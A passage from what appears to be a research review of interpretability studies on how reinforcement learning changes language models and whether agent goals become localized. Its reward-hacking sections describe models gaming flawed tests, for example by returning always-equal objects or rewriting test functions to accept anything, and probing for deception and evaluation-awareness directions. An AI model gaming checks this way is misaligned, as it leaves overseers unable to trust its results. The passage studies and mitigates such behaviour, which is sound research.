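| Contrast | The opening words of the trained model's answer or of the original model's | A connection intact or set to zero |
| Units | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Whole attention blocks and MLP blocks |
| Loss | Change in the next-token probabilities (KL divergence) | Average error in predicting the model's own answer |
| Summary | Which heads pass a cut-off | Statistics over all connections |

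The choice of contrast probably matters most. In *Thinking Sparks!*, a typical pair of openings is "Okay, so I have this problem" and "We'll use Python to help us". Swapping between them finds heads that respond to the style of an answer but misses any mathematics that both styles share. Setting a connection to zero removes everything it carries, including grammar and the model's usual phrasing, and such a large change makes the gradient estimates less reliable.

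The units scored and the loss used also contribute to the difference. If one head in a block takes over work that thirty heads used to share, the block's score may not change. Zhang and colleagues measured each model on its own answers, so part of the change they found may come from differences between those answers.

Different summary statistics could lead to different conclusions even when computed from the same attributions. Suppose a network has 100 connections. Before training, one has an attribution of 10, nine have 2 and ninety have 0.01. After training, these values become 8, 4 and 0.09. With a cut-off of 0.1, the circuit appears unchanged because it contains the same ten connections both times. But intensity has risen by 80%, and kurtosis has fallen from 52 to 10.5.

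These differences are large enough to explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown that they do. The Llama rerun suggests that they are not the whole explanation, since the same method found a compact set of heads in one model and a diffuse set in another. Applying both methods to the same checkpoints would resolve much of the uncertainty about what explains the conflict, but it would not locate a goal, because neither study changed which outcome the model was supposed to pursue.

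### When the concentrated change is formatting

Training can produce a highly concentrated change that has little to do with what a model is trying to achieve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per layer on activations from all the checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same direction and could be compared across checkpoints. They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average activation between the first and last checkpoints.

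Drift was small and gradual, and most of it occurred in about ten features. It was largest near the output, with a maximum of 0.060 at layer 27 compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, delimiters around formulas and breaks between steps. Those that grew weaker responded to things such as the objects and units in a problem.

To see what these features did, the researchers scored answers in two ways. Strict scoring required the correct answer inside the tags that the model had learned to use, while lenient scoring ignored the tags. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Lenient accuracy changed only modestly. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from better formatting of answers that the model could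 already find.

Another 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a separate small set of features that mattered for arithmetic. Ablating these substantially reduced the model's accuracy, while ablating matched formatting features had a negligible effect. The formatting features had changed most during training, so a checkpoint study based only on the largest changes would have missed the features that arithmetic depended on.

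This caution also applies to the heads in *Thinking Sparks!*. The paper contrasted two ways of opening an answer, and how models present answers changes early in training. In Du and colleagues' run, about 86% of the strengthening was complete within 50 steps.

### How many weights change

Some researchers have compared the weights themselves. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are a model's weights before and after training and $n$ is their number, update sparsity is

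$$1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. It is the share of weights that stay the same.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models, across seven algorithms that included GRPO, PPO and DPO, while supervised training changed 85% to 94%. When they repeated the reinforcement learning and updated only the weights it had changed the first time, they got a nearly identical model that did at least as well on their tests.

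The number of weights that change during training seems to depend more on the type of training data than on the use of rewards. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The researchers conclude that a model needs to change less when it learns from text it was already likely to write.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a change to a weight $w$ is lost in rounding unless it is larger than roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, a single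 step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights did not change. Training was therefore adjusting almost every weight in the more precise copy.

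Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, reached a similar conclusion by raising the learning rate, which made most of the sparsity disappear. They also found a flaw in the usual measurement. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, but that is a large change for a very small weight. With a tolerance proportional to each weight's size, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised training.

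For individual models, the measured share of unchanged weights depends heavily on the tolerance. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of weights did not change in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 77.4% for the same model in *Sparsity Curse*, using the fixed tolerance.

The share of parameters that have changed also grows during training. In one run by Mukherjee and colleagues, it rose steadily before levelling off at around 20%. Wu and colleagues saw the same rise in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, while accuracy went up and down. This growth is expected as small changes accumulate and cross the rounding threshold, so it is not evidence that the computation is spreading out.

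It is unclear whether the updates would be as sparse in agents. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work on combining models that others had trained as agents by reinforcement learning. The updates in those models were relatively dense, more like those from supervised training. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a result from agentic training, and it suggests caution about applying their other findings to agents.

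### Why few changed weights do not mean a localized goal

Update sparsity does not measure how localized a change is across neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 incoming weights each. Training could change 0.1% of the layer's weights by changing every incoming weight of one neuron or one incoming weight of every neuron, and update sparsity would be the same in both cases.

Real updates look more like the case where every neuron changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly every layer and weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The updates were also nearly full-rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum rank. An update's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. A sparse update can easily have full rank. For example, changing only the 1,000 diagonal weights of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of the weights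 but can affect the output in all 1,000 directions.

The numbers involved are not small either. In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% to 30% is between 350 million and 2.1 billion.

A map of changed weights can also miss the goal mechanism. Suppose a model learned during pretraining to represent the outcome requested in a prompt, and reinforcement learning only strengthens the connection between this representation and the model's choice of words. The model would need the representation to pursue its goal, but the weights that compute it would not have changed. Researchers could find it by ablation but not by comparing weights.

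Separate training runs tend to change the same weights. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found similar overlap among five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model. They attribute the overlap to the geometry of the original weights, which steers training towards certain regions whatever the task. If so, the overlap reflects the pretrained model more than what it learned from reinforcement learning.

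Separate reinforcement learning runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. Wu and colleagues compared two models trained on mathematics from the same starting point. The runs had often changed the same weights, but their updates were almost at right angles in nearly every layer. Combining such models by standard methods gave worse performance than the average of the two originals, whereas combining supervised models gave better performance.

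### Directions linked to reward hacking

The work most closely related to goals studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. Unlike ordinary mathematics training, reward hacking separates passing the tests from solving the problem.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass without solving the problem by, for example, returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. The researchers used a complete set of tests only for measurement, and counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests and less than 10% of the complete ones. As a 14-billion-parameter model was trained, the share of answers that passed the complete tests peaked at 49%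 and then fell to 12%, while the share of hacks rose to about 65%.

They looked for three abilities: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and working out how to exploit the difference. At each checkpoint, they asked the model about a fixed set of programs, and other language models scored its replies. For each ability, they took the model's activations just before it replied and subtracted the average for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring ones. This gave a direction $v$ in the residual stream, which they could remove from an activation $h$:

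$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{v^{\top} h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this deletes the part of the activation that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone.

Removing all three directions lowered the rate of hacking by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. It barely changed accuracy on coding tasks without the flawed tests, which fell from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered that accuracy to 0.44. This is good evidence that the three directions matter more for exploiting the tests than for programming in general.

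However, the ablation did not simply replace one goal with another. It also reduced answers that passed the incomplete tests and partly solved the problem, and it increased ordinary failures, which did not pass even the incomplete tests. If it had removed the goal of passing the tests and left the goal of solving the problem, honest solutions should have replaced the hacks. Beigi and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the directions are involved in how the model responds to a test, not as a remedy for hacking.

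The result does not show that the mechanism is localized either, since each direction can involve any number of neurons. The directions may also encode knowledge of how the tests work, which a model needs for hacking whether or not it has anything like a goal of passing them.

In its replies, the model's ability to judge correctness reached the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests at step 47, and its ability to exploit them at step 103. Sustained hacking began at step 164. The activations corresponding to each ability reached their own thresholds a few steps before the replies did. These trends show when the abilities become detectable, but not whether they come to depend on fewer units.

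Changing the reward during training was more informative. At step 180, when about 40% of answers were hacks, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But the model's combined score for all three abilities stayed at about 0.73, and when the researchers restored the incomplete tests, hacking became frequent again after 22 steps instead of 164. In other copies, they closed two of the three loopholes, and the model switched to the third.

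A goal realist could take this as a stable goal of earning reward, pursued by whatever means currently work. A reductionist could reply that the model had learned several tricks and that training strengthened whichever ones earned reward. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the model's weights changed throughout. A more telling test would fix the weights, tell the model that one loophole had been closed, and check whether it immediately switched to another. Beigi and colleagues did not tell the model about any changes to its reward.

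### Concept directions that barely move

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two smaller models (3 billion and 4 billion parameters) a more obvious way to cheat, which was to rewrite the function that tested their programs. At first the models often tried this, but their own programs failed the tests they wrote. They then went back to attempting the problems, and after about 25 steps returned to cheating, this time with tests that accepted anything.

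Wu and Tang looked for directions in the models' activations that represented three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding that differed only in the concept. They used 60 pairs to calculate the average difference in activations and the other 20 to check it. They did this for the original model, a model trained without access to the tests, and one trained with access. For all three concepts, the directions in the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the original, where 1 means identical.

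The score for how strongly the models' activations lay along the shortcut direction rose with the rate of cheating in the models that could rewrite the tests and stayed level in those that could not. It also separated cheating answers from others almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), whereas directions for verbosity, formality and coding style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The scores for deception and awareness of evaluation followed the cheating less closely.

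The models may already have had a concept of shortcuts and learned to use it more, which would fit Du and colleagues' finding that training mostly strengthened features the model already had. But Wu and Tang derived the directions from everyday sentences, and training on coding problems probably wouldn't much change how a model represents those. A new mechanism for rewriting tests could therefore have formed elsewhere without changing the directions. The score could also reflect that an answer looks like a shortcut, without measuring anything that helped produce it.

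Wu and Tang tried removing the shortcut direction while the models wrote their answers during training. This suppressed cheating less robustly than using the same score to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. Removing the direction should have been enough if cheating depended on it alone, so the models probably had other ways to cheat, or learned them once that one was blocked.

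## Designing and reading a study of agentic reinforcement learning

A study of a language-model agent that acts over many steps can use most of the methods described so far. But an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so two checkpoints that start the same task soon receive different inputs. If 400 neurons account for a behaviour at one checkpoint and 100 at another, that may be because the checkpoints were in different situations.

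### Reaching a state and acting well in it

Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, measured how much this matters for behaviour by comparing language models trained to imitate demonstrations with models trained by reinforcement learning. In each run, one model acted up to a handoff point, and a second model then took over with the same history, surroundings and number of actions left.

Their most controlled experiment used ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, with tasks such as putting a pencil on a shelf. The handoff happened when the starting model first reached a state exactly two actions from success. The researchers confirmed this distance by trying the available actions. They restored that state by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning, then gave each model two actions to finish the task. The table shows each combination's success rate over 120 runs in rooms not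 used in training.

| | Imitation model finishes | Reinforcement-learning model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model starts | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement-learning model starts | 48.3% | 79.2% |

The reinforcement-learning model was better at both parts of the task. It got within two actions of success in 82.5% of runs, compared with 13.3% for the imitation model. From the same 115 states, it finished 95.7% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% for the imitation model. In one of these states, the agent had just picked up the pencil. The imitation model used its first action to look around and ran out of actions, while the reinforcement-learning model walked to a shelf and put the pencil there.

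The total gain of 73.4 percentage points can't be split into fixed shares for reaching and finishing, because good finishing helps only in runs that get close to success. Switching to the better finisher adds 6.7 points if the imitation model starts the run and about 31 if the reinforcement-learning model starts it.

Liu and Qian counted runs that never got close as failures. Without those runs, the pattern would appear to reverse, with the better finisher's advantage at 50.0 points after an imitation start and 37.4 after a reinforcement-learning start. But only 16 runs by the imitation model would remain, too few to make much of the difference.

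Liu and Qian make no claims about internal mechanisms, but the same problem affects measurements of them. The imitation model never got close in 104 runs, and in 102 of those it kept repeating actions that changed nothing. A k50 measured on that model's own runs would mostly reflect whatever keeps it repeating them. Researchers can avoid this by giving every checkpoint the same situations.

### Replaying the same decisions through every checkpoint

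To compare checkpoints on the same input, researchers record some episodes, cut each one just before a decision, and feed the resulting text to every checkpoint. Differences in activity between checkpoints then come from the weights. Liu and Qian did something similar with TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks. They replayed the full record of messages and tool results up to the starting model's last reply.

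A goal contrast needs two goals that fit the recorded actions equally well. Suppose an agent has to put a pencil either on the shelf or in the drawer. It must pick up the pencil either way, so the researcher can cut the episode right after the pickup, change one word of the instruction, and measure how the agent's preference between walking to the shelf and walking to the drawer shifts. If the recorded agent had already taken a step towards the shelf, its actions would fit the shelf goal better. The researcher also has to remove any written reasoning from the recording, because it may name the shelf.

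Arghal and colleagues found that written reasoning usually determines the action before the model writes it, so the contrast needs two scores. The first is the log-odds of the two actions when the model has to answer without reasoning. The second is the log ratio of how often the model chooses each action over repeated runs with reasoning. For example, if the model goes to the shelf 40 times and the drawer 5 times when told "shelf", and to the shelf 10 times and the drawer 35 times when told "drawer", the contrast in the second score is ln(40/5) − ln(10/35), or 3.33. Adding 0.5 to every count keeps this score finite when the model never chooses one of the actions.

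The recordings should come from more than one checkpoint. In Liu and Qian's experiment, the imitation model finished 58.6% of tasks from states that the other model had reached but only 43.8% from states it had reached itself, although all the states were two actions from success. The second figure comes from only 16 states, but the difference is still a reason to record episodes from an early checkpoint, a late one and a scripted player, and to report the results separately.

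The model from before reinforcement learning also belongs in the comparison, with several samples per decision. Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 randomly sampled attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Researchers who looked only at each checkpoint's most likely action could conclude that training had created a behaviour that was already there.

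### The protocol

1. **Fix the choices.** Write down the decision points, goal pairs, units, thresholds and control behaviours before opening the checkpoints from the confirmatory training runs. Use several runs with different random seeds, and save checkpoints most often near the start, when formatting changes fastest.
2. **Replay.** Run every checkpoint on the same recorded episodes. Base the main conclusions on checkpoints with similar goal-contrast scores.
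3. **Measure clusterability.** Use a score that doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, such as Wang's alignment between what one component writes and another reads. Compare it with the score before reinforcement learning as well as with chance.
4. **Measure attribution sparsity.** Rank heads and neurons on half of the decisions. Calculate the effective number of units for each decision and for the pooled attributions, and check some of the estimates with real swaps at every checkpoint.
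5. **Measure ablation concentration.** On the other half of the decisions, ablate and swap the top-ranked groups, then calculate k50 and selectivity. Do this for a group chosen afresh at each checkpoint and for one fixed group.
6. **Repeat the measurements on the controls.** These include behaviours that have nothing to do with the goal and networks in which the answer is known.
7. **Change the environment.** Test whether units found in one environment control the agent's choice of target in another.

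The fixed group in step 5 can be either a set of neurons or a direction in activation space. The three concept directions that Wu and Tang tracked hardly moved during reinforcement learning, so a direction from the starting model may remain usable throughout training. The fresh search is still necessary because a mechanism can move, as the agreement heads in Pythia did.

Replaying identical text also lets researchers copy activity from one checkpoint into another. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) did this with single attention heads to find which ones carry the change from reinforcement learning. The heads with the largest effects also attended strongly to an empty block in the prompt, where a model's reasoning would normally go. Only five to seven heads in each model gave this block at least 10% of their attention, so the change was fairly concentrated, but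 in heads that respond to a feature of the prompt's format. Copying between checkpoints shows where a change is, but researchers still need the goal contrast to tell whether it concerns a goal.

The ablations take the most compute. With 10 checkpoints from each of 3 training runs, 200 decisions each tested under two goals, and 12 group sizes that are each ablated and swapped, a study requires 288,000 model runs. Sampling 20 reasoned answers for each would raise this to 5.76 million. A study can use less compute by using the score without reasoning for the full sweep, then sampling reasoned answers only for group sizes near the k50 threshold.

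### Networks in which the answer is known

A study may find that goal pursuit is diffuse only because its methods cannot detect a localized goal. Researchers can test this by running the same methods on a network in which they have put the behaviour in a known place.

Ordinary models can't be used to test the study's methods because, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), nobody has an established way to obtain provably correct circuits for them. The paper uses InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. To make one, researchers write a short program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and then train a new transformer to perform the same computation in the same places, with weights more like those of an ordinary model. A similar method could produce an agent whose program has a variable for the current target. If the study's methods work,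 they should find the units that hold this variable.

Reinforcement learning can also be confined to a known part of the model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze all of a model's weights and trained only one vector, which they added to the residual stream at a chosen layer. For many layers, this recovered a substantial part of the improvement in mathematics that came from training the whole model. Everything the model learned in this training was in that vector, so deleting it would restore the original model exactly.

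Yet the vector's effects spread to later layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it shifted the next layer's activity in almost the same direction for every token (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift). The shifts became less uniform in subsequent layers, and were nearly at right angles to the vectors that training had found for those layers. Counting changed activations would therefore show a change in many layers, although training had altered only one. This control shows how much of an apparently diffuse result could come from such downstream effects.

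The control also has limits. A single vector can affect every coordinate of the stream, so it tests whether a method finds the right layer but not whether k50 is accurate. Because the vector is the same for every input, it can't hold a target that changes with the instruction. Its effect can also be trivial. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the last layer, it mainly made the Qwen model start its answers with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy.

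*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a control at the level of individual parameters. It shows that ablating designated parameters can largely remove a behaviour trained into them.

A study also needs a network that has gone through similar training without learning to pursue the goal. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a suitable design from animal research. Two identical copies of a model take the same actions and receive the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on what it does. In their earlier experiment with a small language model, that copy went on to learn a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If k50 falls equally in both copies of an agent, the fall can't be due to learning which actions bring about the outcome.

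They also suggest giving the untrained model a written description of the training history. If it behaves like the trained model and has an equally low k50, training has probably made an existing mechanism the default instead of building a new one. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, and none of those on text-trained models had run this test.

### Does a part from one environment work in another?

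Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, ran a test of this kind on reward hacking. They used transcripts in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on programming tasks for up to 120 turns. Some of the tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating. From the sentences in which it cheated or declined to, they calculated a direction $v$ at one layer. They then limited how far the activity $h$ could extend along it:

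$$h' = h - \max(0,\, v^{\top}h - \tau)\, v,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. Activity below the limit stays the same. Steering vectors from the coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language, without much loss of ability.

The result shows that something is shared between the environments, but it doesn't show that the shared part is small. The direction may also represent the idea of cheating more than an aim. When the researchers translated it into words, the closest matches included "trick" and "disguise".

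Activity measured at a decision point can reflect that the agent is about to act, as well as what it has decided to do. Meek and colleagues found that the average activity for cheating and the average for declining to cheat had a good deal in common (a cosine similarity of 0.35), probably because both tend to come at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it calls a tool. They subtracted one average from the other, which removes much of what the two share. Comparing cheating only with ordinary reasoning could have picked out units that respond whenever the model is about to act. A goal contrast avoids this problem because the agent is about to act under both goals.

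To look for a goal slot, researchers could take the 100 neurons that best account for the choice between shelf and drawer and test whether they also hold the target when the agent fixes software. The agent would run twice on the same program, with instructions to fix a different bug each time. If these neurons hold the target in both environments, swapping their activity between the two runs should make the agent work on the other bug.

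Suppose swapping the household neurons has 45% of the effect of changing the instruction, and swapping the 100 best neurons from the software environment has 65%. The household neurons then have about 69% of the effect of the software neurons, which would be strong evidence of a part shared by both environments. If swapping the household neurons had only 4% of the effect of changing the instruction, about the same as swapping random neurons from the same layers, they would be specific to the household environment.

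Neurons that only relay instructions would also pass this test. Researchers could check for this by having the software agent learn its target indirectly, for example from a log that shows which feature has failed. Neurons that still control which bug the agent chooses are less likely to be responding to the wording of a command.

### Why a falling k50 needs a control

Suppose that k50 for the goal contrast falls from 400 neurons to 100 during reinforcement learning. This looks like a fourfold concentration of goal-directed computation. But over the same checkpoints, k50 for matching verbs to subjects falls from 300 to 90. Dividing one change by the other gives the excess concentration:

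$$\frac{400/100}{300/90} = \frac{4}{3.33} = 1.2.$$

If the goal circuit had shrunk in the same proportion as the grammar circuit, it would have ended with 120 neurons. It ended with 100, so only a small part of the decrease is specific to the goal circuit.

The control is necessary because circuits that serve no goal also shrink, as Yao and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement after the models had learned it. In their larger model, k50 was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Because k50 can change twofold within a single run, an excess by a factor of 1.2 would be convincing only if it recurred across many training runs.

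Grammar may not be enough as the only control. A language model learns grammar before reinforcement learning starts, so its grammar circuit may not change even if the circuits for everything the agent practises become more compact. The study should add a second control skill that improves during the same training but doesn't depend on the goal, such as writing tool calls in the correct format. If k50 for that skill fell from 500 to 50, the goal circuit's fourfold fall would not be unusual. The control circuits should also start at about the same size as the goal circuit, since a circuit of eight neurons can't shrink much.

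### What the results would mean for the dispute about goals

The table gives the most natural reading of each pattern for the two sides, assuming that the controls have ruled out a general trend.

| Result | Goal realism | Goal reductionism | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer parts, but different ones in each environment | The parts could be local readers of a shared goal stored elsewhere | Fits well: training has refined separate heuristics | Search for units that influence these parts in every environment |
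| One small part sets the target in every environment | Fits well: this is what a goal slot would look like | The part could relay instructions or trigger a habit | Change the value of the outcome |
| Many parts throughout training | The goal could be a pattern spread over many units | Fits, if different heuristics use different units | Swap one pattern and try it on new goals |
| The measures disagree | No clear support | No clear support | Run the same measures on a network with a known goal part |

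Finding a shared part would do the most to resolve the dispute, because we would have little reason to expect one if the network used only a collection of local heuristics. The strongest reductionist reply is that a localized part may still be only a habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* sets out the two criteria psychologists use to call an animal's action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome at the time. A habit is instead a response to a cue.

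Habitual and goal-directed behaviour both depend on particular brain regions. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* reports that damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevents habits from forming, while damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum stops animals from adjusting when an outcome loses its value. Finding that a behaviour depends on a small region therefore doesn't show whether it is habitual or goal-directed. Localization also doesn't always increase with practice. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* found that the difference between the two regions faded.

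Researchers distinguish goals from habits by making an outcome worthless after the subject has learned to earn it. Schulz and Scheuber adapt this test to language-model agents. The researcher either tells the trained agent that the outcome is now worthless or sets the reward for it to zero in a separate phase of training. The agent then acts without feedback, so it can't learn during the test. A goal-directed agent stops pursuing the outcome, while a habitual one continues. If the agent continues, the researcher can silence the suspected link from cue to response. The agent should regain its sensitivity to the outcome's value if an overly strong habit was responsible.

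Both ways of removing the outcome's value have weaknesses in a study of localization. An agent that stops when told the outcome is worthless may just be following another instruction, while further training may change the units under study. Using both methods would help because their weaknesses differ. Assuming that longer training produces habits is also risky. Schulz and Scheuber note that five attempts to create habits in healthy people through overtraining all failed.

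Reductionists can also cite the hospital planner in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Its objective had a known location, but Belrose and Pope expect its plans merely to fool the classifier. A realist who locates a part that scores outcomes therefore also needs to show that changing the part's contents makes the agent pursue the new outcome competently, including in situations unlike those in training.

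Goal realists' strongest reply is that a real goal may be spread across many neurons, like the goal's direction in the earlier example of 1,000 neurons, so a diffuse goal is weak evidence against their view. To test this reply, researchers could learn an activity pattern from some pairs of goals and use it to set new goals in a new environment. If this worked, it would show that the network has one internal variable for its target, however many neurons carry it. If each goal and environment needed its own pattern, the reductionist account would be more plausible.

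Realists can also question the argument that a general goal-pursuing engine would need too many resources. One search procedure that works in many situations may need less machinery than a separate rule for each, so training could favour it. A goal contrast would miss most of such an engine. Researchers who find only a small goal slot, or only context-bound parts, should therefore also look for units whose removal stops the agent from pursuing any goal but leaves its other abilities intact.

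When measures disagree, the interpretation depends on which ones. If k50 falls well below its controls while clusterability stays flat, goal pursuit may have become localized without becoming modular. If attribution becomes concentrated but k50 doesn't fall, the attribution method may be missing backup units. Probes and interventions can also disagree, as they did for Arghal and colleagues. A disagreement that also appears in a network built with a known goal part probably comes from the methods, but if the measures agree on that network, the disagreement is more likely to reflect how the agent works.
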